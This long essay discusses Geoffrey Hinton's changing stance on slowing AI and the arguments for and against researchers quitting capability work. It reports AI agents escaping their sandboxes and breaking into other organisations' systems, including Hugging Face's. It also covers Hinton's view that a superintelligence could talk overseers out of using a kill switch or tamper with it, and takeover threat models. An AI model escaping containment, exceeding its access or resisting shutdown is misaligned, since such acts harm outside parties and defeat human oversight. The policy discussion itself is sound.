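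He spoke even more warmly of Amodei's plan on a podcast on 6 October. When the host, Nayeema Raza, asked him about it, he gave it an A, with an A+ for the courage to propose it in public, according to Huxiu. He was impressed that the head of a frontier company would admit that safety might conflict with the company's interests. He has often complained that companies support regulation only in general, and in July 2025 he summed up their attitude as "show us the regulation and we won't like it".

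In the same interview he refused to choose between racing ahead and stopping. He said that AI has too many valuable uses and too much money behind it to stop, and that some companies and countries would agree to slow down while others would not. He suggested thinking of regulation more as a steering wheel than as a brake. The comparison does not fit Amodei's plan well, because limits on how fast capabilities advance are a brake.

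His main proposal was that frontier models should need approval before release, as drugs do. At present a company can release a model based largely on its own tests and deal with problems later. Under Hinton's proposal, it would first need evidence and an independent assessment. He had heard the idea in September at the briefing that the independent senator Bernie Sanders led for US senators. He came away slightly more hopeful about politicians, although he noted that the senators who attended were the ones already worried about AI.

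Unlike a drug, which does nothing until somebody takes it, an AI model can cause trouble before its release. Raza asked Hinton whether a model could escape if the company had decided not to release it. Hinton said that a stored model does nothing, and that the danger begins when the company runs it for testing. Approval before release would come too late to prevent such an escape.

On 13 October, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined about 400 other scientists in an open letter on containment, the methods developers use to keep a model inside the computer environment where they run it. Constantin reports that the signatories want an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack, and to record failures. They also want developers to disconnect such models from the internet by default (Kervin, 2026, *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*) and want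 AI breaches made public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

These are rules about how to handle dangerous models, and a company could follow all of them without slowing the training of its next model. It is unclear how powerful the proposed body would be. According to the headline of Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), it would enforce the standards, which takes much more power than setting them and keeping records. It would need a right to inspect, and Hinton had told Dearlove that countries would never open their servers to outsiders. Without that right, it would depend on companies and governments to report their own failures.

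Hinton doubts that governments could rely on switching off a dangerous system. In September a US senator tried to rush through a bill that would have let the government shut down any AI system that looked dangerous, but one Republican colleague blocked it. The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026) reports that Hinton told CNN that week that such a switch would not work in the long run. He had explained why to One Decision the year before, saying that a superintelligent system could persuade the people in charge of the switch not to use it and might interfere with the mechanism itself. This is hardly a reason to do without a switch for current models, but it means that a decision not to have superintelligence would have to come before anyone built it.

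Hinton thinks it may take a serious incident before governments regulate AI properly, according to TechRadar's summary of his view in November 2026. He had said much the same to One Decision about autonomous weapons, which he thinks nobody will stop countries from building. His one hope was that countries would agree to give them up after using them, as they did with chemical weapons after the First World War. That could work for a cyberattack or a swarm of drones, because people could still make rules afterwards, but not for loss of control. "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance," he told the Guardian on the day of the containment letter.

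In the *Firing Line* interview, he again asked the public to demand regulation and called it absurd to let AI companies regulate themselves. He also said it was not yet too late to prevent a takeover, but that it might be within a few years.

That month he also spoke to Channel 4 News about Anthropic. Kennedy reports that he was glad the company warned of the dangers but was not convinced by its argument for continuing in case China gets there first. She places him "definitely" in the "slow it down, fast" camp. The account of his doubts and the label are in her words. She quotes him directly only on whether to join such a company, a question he raises and leaves open.

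### His statements by date

A joint text is one that Hinton signed or co-wrote with others, so its wording may not be his.

| Date | Subject | Position | Whose words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2023 | Stopping | Cannot stop progress; China would carry on, and checking is very hard | His, in BigDATAwire |
| 3 May 2023 | Stopping | Might be rational, but naive to expect | Paraphrase by Brown |
| Early May 2023 | Pausing | "Utterly unrealistic" | His, in Daniel |
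| 5 May 2023 | Stopping | Continue, with comparable resources for safety | His, in Daniel |
| 9 February 2024 | Slowing | Will not solve the problem | His, in Balakrishnan and McIntyre |
| 9 February 2024 | Regulating | Keep large models closed | Partly his, in Balakrishnan and McIntyre |
| May 2024 | Regulating | A third of research budgets for safety; governments ready to order halts | Joint text |
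| July 2025 | Stopping | No chance of it; harder to monitor than nuclear weapons | His, in One Decision |
| October 2025 | Banning superintelligence | Prohibit it until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support | Joint text |
| September 2026 | Slowing | Amodei's warning is sensible; foolish to build superintelligence before solving control | Paraphrase by Wood |
| 6 October 2026 | Stopping, regulating | AI will not stop; companies should prove models safe before release | Summary by Huxiu |
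| 13 October 2026 | Regulating | International body for containment standards | Joint text, described by Constantin |
| November 2026 | Slowing | Unconvinced by the argument for pressing on because of China | Paraphrase by Kennedy |
| November 2026 | Regulating | The public should demand it; self-regulation is absurd | Translation by 观察者网 |

Hinton's refusal to support a halt is better documented than his support for a slowdown. Much of the evidence for the refusal comes from transcripts and direct quotations. His support for a slowdown is known mainly from paraphrases, one of them in Chinese, and he doesn't plainly say in any published sentence that companies should slow down. Still, three journalists using separate interviews in September, October and November 2026 described much the same attitude, and it's unlikely that all of them misunderstood him.

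### What he has dropped and what he has kept

Hinton still accepts most of the argument he gave in 2023. In October 2026 he said again that AI has great benefits in science, medicine and education, that some companies and countries will refuse to slow down, and that development will therefore continue. His remark about being better off without AI suggests he has become less sure that the benefits outweigh the harm. He still wants far more safety research. On *Firing Line* he called it close to madness that hardly anyone is studying how to prevent AI from destroying humanity when many experts think it could well do so.

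Hinton has dropped the claim that slowing down would not help. He hasn't explained why, but the most likely reason is that he now thinks there is much less time. He said on *Firing Line* that he used to expect superintelligence in 10 or 20 years, and that people inside the big companies now fear it will come within a few years. In October he told Raza that governments might have only a year or two to prepare. If governments have two years to prepare, a one-year delay gives them 50 per cent more time, compared with 5 per cent more if they have 20.

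A shorter deadline makes a slowdown more valuable but no more likely. Amodei's essay may have affected Hinton's view of how likely one is, since the head of a frontier company was now asking for limits on his own industry. Even a partial slowdown can be useful. If only some companies agreed to one, a person who wanted more time might count it as progress, even though anyone who wanted a halt would consider it a failure.

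Hinton has changed his mind about China less than Kennedy's report might suggest. He said in 2023 that the Chinese would not stop, and he still expects some countries to carry on. Anthropic's argument, as Kennedy describes it, is that a careful American company should hurry because China may get there first. Hinton can believe that China will continue and still reject that conclusion, for example because he expects an uncontrollable superintelligence to be equally dangerous whichever country builds it. In 2023, however, he treated China as reason enough not to support a pause, and in 2026 he no longer seems to treat it as a reason not to support a slowdown.

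Hinton has not explained what he now thinks about verification, and this is the largest gap in his present position. In July 2025 he considered it almost impossible, but he has since backed a prohibition and an international body that would both be weak without it. He may believe that countries would allow limited inspections for a narrow purpose such as preventing escapes. He may also think that an agreement some people will break is better than none.

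### Advice to researchers

These statements all concern companies and governments. Hinton does not appear to have told researchers at frontier companies to resign or stop doing capability research. After winning the Nobel Prize in October 2024, he said that many of the best young researchers should work on safety, and that governments should force large companies to give these safety researchers the computing power they need. He did not say that those who stayed in capability research were doing wrong. He gave young researchers similar advice in the interview with Zhao.

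Hinton does admire some people who left AI companies. Asked on *Firing Line* whether the danger of extinction is exaggerated, he argued that experts who had made a sacrifice by leaving Anthropic, OpenAI or Google to warn the public are more believable than people who say there is nothing to worry about and have a financial interest in saying so. When the host suggested that he was one of those who left to warn the public, he joked that he had also been old and wanted to watch more Netflix.

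His own departure from Google comes closer to an argument for leaving. He told One Decision that his boss there had invited him to stay, do safety research and say whatever he liked. He refused because "You can't take their money and then not be influenced" by the company's interests, and he expected to end up censoring himself. This reasoning applies to safety researchers as much as to anyone else at a frontier company. But it is about the freedom to speak, so it is a weak reason to leave for someone who wants to do useful experiments and doesn't want to speak publicly.

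Huxiu also reports that Hinton thinks young people who refuse to use AI because of its risks are misguided, since the technology will not go away. He was talking about using AI, which a person can do while still declining to help develop it.

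## The case for researchers to stop working on capabilities

Hinton does not ask the staff of AI companies to resign, but some people who share his fears do. They make four arguments, often several at once. The first is that capabilities research may hasten a disaster before safety research is ready for it. The second is that it may expose people to a risk they never accepted. The third is that it may make the researcher complicit in a wrong that would happen anyway. The fourth is that people may find a warning easier to believe from someone who has given up a well-paid job.

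### Yudkowsky, Soares and the campaigners

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, and Nate Soares is its president. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, they spent years on the alignment problem, the question of how to make an AI's aims match those of people, and concluded that nobody knows how to solve it. In September 2025 they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If anybody builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", they write in a passage quoted by The Decoder, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

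Yudkowsky and Soares, like Hinton, start from the fact that nobody designs the inner workings of a neural network. Training rewards behaviour, and a system can behave well for reasons its makers did not intend. People evolved a taste for sugar because it supplied energy, then invented sweeteners that supply none. A superintelligence would probably also end up wanting something odd, and it would have uses for the matter and energy that people need to live. People would lose the conflict, and they would get only one attempt at preventing it, because a method that works on models too weak to take over may fail on the first model that can. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach after launch.

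The reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* once asked MIRI why he should give it money rather than a more conventional group, and MIRI answered "moral clarity". He says most people who work on AI safety, himself included, are instead uncertain and confused.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main demand is for governments to agree to an international treaty that bans training more capable AI and controls the chips needed for it. A researcher could therefore agree with their whole book and still keep working on capabilities until the ban took effect.

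Appeals to researchers come mostly from campaigners and people who have quit. Holly Elmore founded the American branch of PauseAI, which campaigns for binding limits on frontier development. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Elmore (2025) wrote, "Wake up and quit." Fortune (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September, asking his former colleagues whether they want to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind. The online post *Do you work at an AI lab?* also asks readers to quit. One commenter found its tone counterproductive because the post makes claims about what readers secretly believe that are often wrong.

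### Expected harm

This argument has four premises:

1. Superintelligence built with present methods may well cause a catastrophe.
2. Safety research could make that less likely, but it needs time.
3. Capability research leaves it less time.
4. The benefits of getting AI sooner do not make up for the extra risk.

If all four are true, a capability researcher should expect to do more harm than good.

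Some people who run capability research accept much of this. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that AI companies could not responsibly keep "scaling at maximum speed" for long because none had made enough progress on aligning and monitoring their models (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). The month before, OpenAI's agents had escaped their intended environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development.

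A critic can attack the second premise by arguing that safety research needs capable models more than it needs time. Researchers could not study how models behave when they suspect a test until there were models that could suspect one. If capability research stopped, safety researchers would be left studying systems that may have little in common with the dangerous ones. Kraus (2025) also argues, in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, that Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled the matter. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who argued with Elmore under her post, thinks that today's systems and their near successors look fairly safe.

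Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that lessons from a weaker model may not carry over to one that can take control. That is a good answer to anyone who expects to learn everything by trial and error, but it also casts doubt on how much safety research could achieve during a pause. A more modest and more convincing reply is that existing models already misbehave in ways nobody can fully explain, so safety researchers have years of work to do on them.

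How likely a catastrophe must be to justify a delay depends on how much the delay would reduce the risk. About 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 per cent of the 8.2 billion alive. Suppose, very generously, that a safe superintelligence would end death on the day it arrived. Each year of delay would then mean 62 million preventable deaths. Even so, counting only people now alive, a year's delay would on average save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the threshold falls to 0.075 percentage points. It falls further if we also count the future generations that extinction would prevent.

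AI researchers commonly put the chance of catastrophe at 10 or 20 per cent, and sometimes far higher, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 10 per cent would have to believe that an extra year of safety research removes about a thirteenth of that risk. At 1 per cent, the figure Hinton mentioned in October 2026, the year would have to remove three-quarters of it, which is much harder to believe. A very high estimate can also weaken the case for one person to stop. If disaster is nearly certain with any method like today's, a short delay saves hardly anyone, and only a long halt would help.

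The size of a researcher's contribution does not affect whether the added risk outweighs the earlier benefits, because both scale with it. Hinton guessed that AI would have arrived a week or two later without him. On the generous assumption above, a two-week delay would mean about 2.4 million more deaths. If a year's delay lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, two weeks would also save about 3.2 million lives on average. The stakes are therefore large even if he made as little difference as he guessed. This calculation assumes that a researcher's absence causes some delay, which is false if the replaceability argument is right.

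### Consent

The consent argument holds that companies building superintelligence are acting wrongly even if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm, because they are exposing everyone to a serious risk. Nobody may impose such a risk on people without their agreement, the argument goes, and most people have not been asked. Similarly, a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who has refused, even if he is right that the operation would do her good.

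In The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon charges that the companies are "gambling with our lives", which is partly a complaint about whose lives are at risk. PauseAI puts the burden of proof on "the people doing the building". The 2025 statement that Hinton signed required "strong public buy-in" as well as scientific agreement, so its signatories thought proof of safety would not be enough.

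A consent requirement is hard to defend because people impose risks on one another all the time. A driver might kill a pedestrian who never agreed to let him drive, and an airliner might crash into a house. If every such risk required the consent of everyone exposed, one objector could ground every aircraft. A halt would also affect people without their consent, including patients who might die waiting for a drug that AI would have discovered.

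The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has suggested an answer to the first problem. He thinks it is acceptable to expose a person to a risk if the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. The pedestrian benefits from ambulances and deliveries, she may also drive, and the law makes drivers take tests and buy insurance. AI companies can say that everyone will benefit from AI, but they can't point to anything like the rest of that system. As for the patients, most people think failing to provide a new cure is different from putting someone in danger. A person who rejects that distinction will find the consent argument much weaker, and will probably go back to adding up expected harms.

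This argument works even if the probability of extinction is quite low, as long as it is higher than the risks people ordinarily tolerate from one another. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as the most that an industrial site should impose on a member of the public. A 1 per cent chance of extinction over 30 years is about 1 in 3,000 per year for each person, more than three times that limit. So the argument still has force at the lowest figure Hinton has given, where the argument from expected harm starts to weaken.

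It is less clear what this means for an employee. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked for the foundation Open Philanthropy, thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. But in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. His view is compatible with taking the job if the wrong lies in the company's decision to build the technology and he can make the result better. A critic who thinks he shares in that wrong needs a further argument.

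### Complicity

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that no single crew's bombs made a noticeable difference to the fire. If people are responsible only for the difference they make, then no crew member did anything wrong, however wrong the raid was. Kutz rejects this conclusion and holds that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally participate in it.

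The argument applies to AI only if it is wrong to race towards superintelligence and wrong to take part knowingly in wrongdoing, even when it would go ahead without you. If both are true, a researcher can have reason to refuse even if someone else would quickly take her place.

Elmore comes close to this view when she calls a typical employee "a henchman for a supervillain megaproject". A commenter asked her what would happen if effective altruists left the companies en masse. Effective altruists belong to a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and many of those at the companies do safety research. Elmore answered that "almost nothing would change at the labs", but she still wants them to leave.

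Her argument also depends on results, not just on complicity. She thinks people who left would speak more freely and put pressure on the companies from outside. She also says that in 2016 she favoured putting safety-minded people into OpenAI, when it was small enough for them to influence. If taking part were wrong whatever it achieved, putting them there would have been wrong too. Her main worry seems to be corruption. She believes that pay, prestige and friendships change an employee's judgment long before the employee changes a company of a thousand people.

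Cotton-Barratt replied that this did not match his impression of the people he knew, and that working at a company can give someone expertise and a better platform for warning others. Another commenter, Jason, wondered whether people could protect themselves by living well below their salary, keeping friends outside the company and publicly committing in advance to leave under certain circumstances. These sound like sensible precautions against corruption, but they don't address complicity, because someone who hasn't been corrupted can still take part in a wrong.

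Critics of the complicity argument say that it puts a researcher's clear conscience ahead of other people's lives. They argue that refusing to do the work helps nobody if the outcome will be the same, and does harm if the researcher could have made the system slightly safer.

A defender can answer that she refuses out of concern for the people at risk, and that her own purity has little to do with it. A man who declines to join a mob need not be thinking about himself, even if the mob is large enough to do its harm without him. This answer seems right when the researcher can make no difference. It is less persuasive when staying would prevent serious harm, and few people would praise the man if he could have talked the mob out of it.

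The complicity argument does not specify how likely harm from AI must be before researchers should stop. That threshold depends on the argument used to show that the companies are acting wrongly. If the companies are doing something wrong other than creating a risk, such as helping a government spy on its citizens, the complicity argument does not depend on a probability.

### Testimony

Most people can't judge for themselves whether AI is likely to kill them, so they have to decide whom to believe. The people who know most about frontier models usually work for the companies that sell them. Some listeners suspect them of playing down the danger to protect their jobs, and others of exaggerating it to make the product sound powerful. A researcher who gives up her job and shares has less reason to do either. Economists call this a costly signal, which is informative because someone who did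 not believe what she was saying would be unlikely to give up so much.

Hinton gave this reason on *Firing Line* for believing the experts who had left. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, and said he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" its value, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still owns shares in OpenAI, which makes his warnings less credible if such warnings work as advertising, but more credible if they lower the share price.

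Outsiders may also doubt that researchers who warn of extinction mean it if they keep working on capabilities. A columnist in UnHerd (2025) wrote that protesters who want to stop superintelligence are underreacting if they really think it is likely to kill everyone, and the same could be said of these researchers.

A sacrifice shows that someone is sincere, but sincere people are often wrong. Fortune quotes the journalist Ian Krietzberg's complaint that Coxon revealed no non-public information and described no specific wrongdoing. Resignations are also a biased sample, because the most frightened people are the most likely to leave. After leaving, a person soon loses track of what the newest models can do.

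The best reply is that sincerity was one of the things in doubt. A listener who had dismissed talk of extinction as marketing learns something from a resignation, even if it comes with no new facts about AI. She should then ask what the person who resigned saw and whether others who saw it agree. Researchers can also show sincerity without resigning. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed a letter about being able to pace AI development, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. A public warning from so many people who still depend on the industry is hard to dismiss as the view of a few malcontents, although signing was less risky, and so weaker evidence of sincerity, once OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter.

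The argument doesn't depend on any particular probability of catastrophe. A researcher who thinks the risk is 2 per cent, and that the public believes it is zero, has something worth saying. But she has to report her real estimate, because a dramatic exit can make the risk sound much higher than she thinks it is.

### What a researcher would have to give up

The arguments ask for different kinds of withdrawal, so someone can satisfy one and fall short of another.

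| Argument | Leave the company? | Leave capability research? | Refuse particular projects? | Withhold results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | Only if her other work there also speeds up AI | Yes | Enough if the rest of her work adds little to capabilities | Yes, if they would help others build stronger models |
| Consent | Not necessarily | Yes, on systems that put the public at risk | Enough if the other projects carry only ordinary risks | Yes, if they would spread the risk |
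| Complicity | Yes, if the company's main project is wrong | Not enough if her new work still supports that project | Enough if only those projects are wrong | Not enough while she goes on contributing |
| Testimony | Yes, and publicly | Too little for outsiders to notice | Only if she says so and it costs her something | No; she should publish her reasons |

It is hardest to decide whether safety researchers should stop. The expected-harm argument implies that people who study how to detect deception in models should usually stay, unless their results mainly help the company sell a better product. Elmore wants them to leave because she believes safety teams improve the companies' reputations without changing what the companies build.

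Withholding results is the least demanding option for a researcher who wants to keep her job, and companies already do it for commercial reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares would go further and make it illegal to publish research on more powerful AI techniques. A researcher can also agree to stop only if others do. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a coordinated work stoppage, and the first step would be to ask employees whether they would sign any version of a conditional pledge.

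### Stopping everything or stopping one thing

Yudkowsky and Soares object to anyone building superintelligence with present methods, whichever company does it. Others who want a broad halt would allow more work to continue. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called in November 2026 for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models and making them more secure. Under his plan, many researchers could stop advancing AI capabilities without changing employer. Coxon has suggested that preventing a global race may eventually require a temporary ban on improving capabilities, according to Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*.

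The computer scientist Cal Newport objects specifically to agents that companies let run for long periods with a language model in charge. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic could stop working on them today with almost no effect on their projected revenue, because most of what people like doing with language models doesn't require agents like these. He sees superintelligence as closer to an article of faith in Silicon Valley than a forecast, so his case doesn't depend on how likely extinction is. A researcher who agreed with him would only have to refuse to work on such agents.

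Other researchers object to what a company does with its models. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising plans and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users. New York Magazine interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. According to a summary published by Huxiu, some feared losing control of AI, others opposed military work, and some had left because they thought they could study unemployment and social change better from outside.

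A researcher who objects to one company's conduct can reasonably move to a competitor that behaves better, and many do change companies. The Algorithmic Bridge gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, who left OpenAI and later joined Anthropic, and compares such people to passengers who jump from one sinking ship to another. The comparison is fair only if the researcher's objection applies to every company. Someone who left OpenAI over advertising could work for a rival without inconsistency, but someone who left because she expected superintelligence to kill everyone would need to explain why she was now helping a different company build it.

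## The case for researchers to continue

Some people who do capability research think Hinton is wrong about the danger. Others think he may be right but consider the benefits worth the risk. Many people at Anthropic share most of his fears and conclude that careful developers should build powerful AI before careless ones do. These views can lead to the same choice of job, but they partly conflict. Anthropic's argument gives sceptics little reason to do the work, because if AI is harmless, it hardly matters who builds it first.

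### LeCun, Ng and other sceptics

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, disagrees with both about the risk. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He also dismissed the incidents of summer 2026 in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. In his view, the agents did exactly what people had asked, and they got out because the companies had built "leaky" sandboxes, the closed environments used to test models.

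Hinton's argument requires only that more control is useful for almost any goal, so it applies even to a machine that obeys its instructions. Flaws in the sandbox explain how the agents got out, but an agent that breaks into another company's computers while carrying out its instructions is still a fairly good illustration of his argument.

LeCun gave further reasons against slowing down in Seoul on 12 October. According to the Korean news site inews24, he said that today's AI is not clever enough to control people and that, outside mathematics and software, it mostly reproduces what people already know. He expects progress to come gradually and in many fields, so that no superhuman system will suddenly appear. He also said that developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft, given proper safety standards.

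Mathematics and software are large exceptions, because AI research consists mostly of them. The jet comparison also supports Hinton's position more than LeCun's. Aircraft are safe partly because regulators make manufacturers prove that a new model can fly before it carries passengers, and Hinton wants a similar rule for frontier models.

LeCun's own plans raise another difficulty. He founded a company, AMI Labs, and says AI needs entirely new systems that understand their surroundings and predict what will happen next. If today's models are harmless because they lack these abilities, the systems he wants to build may not be. He has long argued that engineers can build firm limits into such systems. That may be true, but nobody has yet tested such a design at that level of ability.

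Andrew Ng, who helped start Google Brain, Google's deep-learning project, thinks the industry exaggerates the danger on purpose. In September 2026 he called the warnings "much more science fiction than science" and said companies were stoking fear to win publicity and shape regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). He had already accused some companies of pushing governments to burden their competitors, including those that publish their models' weights, and some entrepreneurs of using the supposed dangers to attract investors (Ng, 2025, *The Psychology of AI Doom*).

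He is probably right about some of them, but a warning can benefit the person who gives it and still be true. Hinton also had no AI company to promote when he gave his. Constantin found that the September wave of alarmed posts came from people imitating one another, and she saw no sign of a campaign.

In 2023 Ng put the chance of AI causing human extinction at about one in 10 million over a century. This is 100,000 times lower than the 1 per cent that Hinton mentioned in October, and a tenth of the risk that the philosopher Toby Ord assigns to asteroids and comets, which astronomers can at least count. Doubting AI takeover stories is a reason for a low estimate, but it hardly justifies one this low.

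Michael I. Jordan, another pioneer of machine learning, focuses on the people who worry about AI. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that many young staff at AI companies are naive, have never done real engineering, and resign to feel virtuous while keeping their stock options. This may be true of some people, but it doesn't describe Hinton, Bengio or OpenAI's chief scientist.

A researcher who agrees with the sceptics has no reason to quit over the risk of extinction. She might still object to her employer's military contracts or treatment of users, and Ng and Jordan have not answered those objections.

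### Medicine and the cost of delay

One argument for continuing is that, although AI may be dangerous, researchers can reduce the danger as they go, and people will die waiting for AI's benefits if research stops. Hinton makes part of this argument himself, since he expects AI to do a great deal for health care.

Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If more capable AI would lead to a cure for every cancer, and a halt would delay that cure by five years, the halt would lead to about 50 million more deaths, equal to 0.61 per cent of the people now alive. If we count only people now alive, the halt is worthwhile when five more years of safety research lower the chance of extinction by more than 0.61 percentage points.

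Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. At the present rate of births, about 100 billion more people would be born in the next 750 years. Let L be the number of lives lost because of a delay, N the number of people alive now, F the number of future people, and w the weight of each future person compared with someone alive today. The delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by L / (N + wF).

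| Weight of each future person | Fall in the chance of extinction that justifies a five-year halt |
|---|---|
| None | 0.61 percentage points |
| One tenth | 0.27 percentage points |
| Full | 0.046 percentage points |

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent and gives future people no weight can reasonably continue, because a five-year halt would have to remove three-fifths of that risk to be worth the delay. If she gives future people full weight, removing a twentieth of the risk is enough to justify stopping. With Ng's figure, the halt is a mistake under any of these weights, because eliminating the risk entirely would save about 820 people now alive, or 11,000 if future people count in full.

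Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who questioned Hinton in 2015, has reached very different conclusions about how much delay is worth accepting for safety, depending on whose lives he considers. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he imagined people settling other galaxies and calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considered only people now alive. Since they will all die of something anyway, he compared superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

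The surgery comparison can justify enormous risks. If a person has 40 years left and a safe superintelligence would give her 400, building it leaves her life expectancy unchanged even if it has a 90 per cent chance of killing her. But this compares building superintelligence with never building it, and most people who want a halt want a delay. A patient who can have the same operation in five years, with a better surgeon, risks only dying before then. For the average person that risk is about 4 per cent, so waiting is worthwhile if it makes the operation safer by more than that. In Bostrom's models, the best course is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before putting it to full use.

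The cancer example may also overstate the case for continuing. Narrow systems such as AlphaFold may provide much of the medical benefit, and many proposals for a halt would allow these systems.

A supporter of continuing could answer that a delay may increase the risk. If researchers stopped for five years while chip makers carried on, they would resume with far more computing power and might jump quickly from safe systems to dangerous ones. People in the field call this a hardware overhang. Safety researchers would have less time with models that resemble the dangerous ones but can't yet do much harm. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from a career-advice non-profit, describes the argument and notes that OpenAI has made it. It adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, weakened his own case by pursuing large ventures to produce more computing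 power. The argument has less force against the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want, which would also control chips.

### Anthropic's reasoning

Anthropic's position is unusual because its leaders accept much of the case against what they do. Put step by step, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it.
2. It would be better if the leading developers included some who care about safety.
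3. A leading developer can study the most capable models, which outsiders often cannot do.
4. It can also influence its rivals and the laws that govern them all.
5. These advantages outweigh the harm of adding another strong competitor.

The first two steps come from a passage in which Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet". kouteiheika, a commenter on Hacker News, quoted the passage to mock it, and said the greater danger was that rich and powerful people would keep the technology to themselves.

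Some evidence supports the fourth step. In 2023 Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy", which tied its safety measures to the abilities of its models, and 80,000 Hours thinks this influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies within a year. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that when Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. They would have paid less attention to the head of a small research institute, although it is easy for a company to agree in public.

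Anthropic's influence on the law is harder to judge. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticises Amodei for proposing transparency laws first and binding rules later, although he had warned that binding rules might be necessary in less than a year. California took nearly three years after the launch of ChatGPT to pass a fairly mild transparency law. In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, explained that the draft put months-old proposals into legal language and left out newer ideas, such as limits on the pace of development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that people take a draft as what the company is asking for, so a weak draft suggests that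 the company would settle for a weak law.

Joe Carlsmith's explanation of why he joined Anthropic is more persuasive than the company's own, because he concedes so much. He thinks there is at least a 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity's future. He also thinks that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that the medical and economic benefits do not yet justify trying. The only good reason he sees for a company to try is that someone else will.

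He still thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A frontier company can publish evidence of alarming behaviour in its own models, set an example for others and support a pause when the time comes. He likes the industry less when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he notes that this comparison can mislead if it ignores what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some of them might be doing excellent safety research elsewhere.

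Carlsmith's decision doesn't depend on that judgment, because he believes that a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall. On this view, a safety researcher at Anthropic could be right to stay even if the company should never have existed. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, seems to have reasoned in a similar way. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in September he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term and announced that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team. This reasoning defends a safety researcher's choice of employer. It is a much weaker defence of a colleague who is training the next model, because she contributes to the part of the company's work that Carlsmith regards as harmful.

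### Competition and weakened promises

Critics say that a careful company speeds up the race it joins. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, partly over differences about safety, and started another company building frontier models. Jacob Coxon, who worked at both companies, said they care more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety, according to Fortune's report on his resignation (2026). Hinton was also unconvinced when he heard the argument that Anthropic must continue in case China gets there first.

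A company can't easily claim to have changed its rivals' safety policies but not their pace. A successful model from Anthropic puts pressure on OpenAI just as a good safety policy does, and probably more. This weakens the defense that one more competitor adds little speed because OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies would be racing anyway, though that defense may still be right.

In its original scaling policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, the argument for dropping them is that a company that stopped alone would lose ground to other developers without making the world much safer. The newsletter also describes a vicious circle in which weaker commitments speed up development, and faster development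 gives every company a reason to weaken its commitments again.

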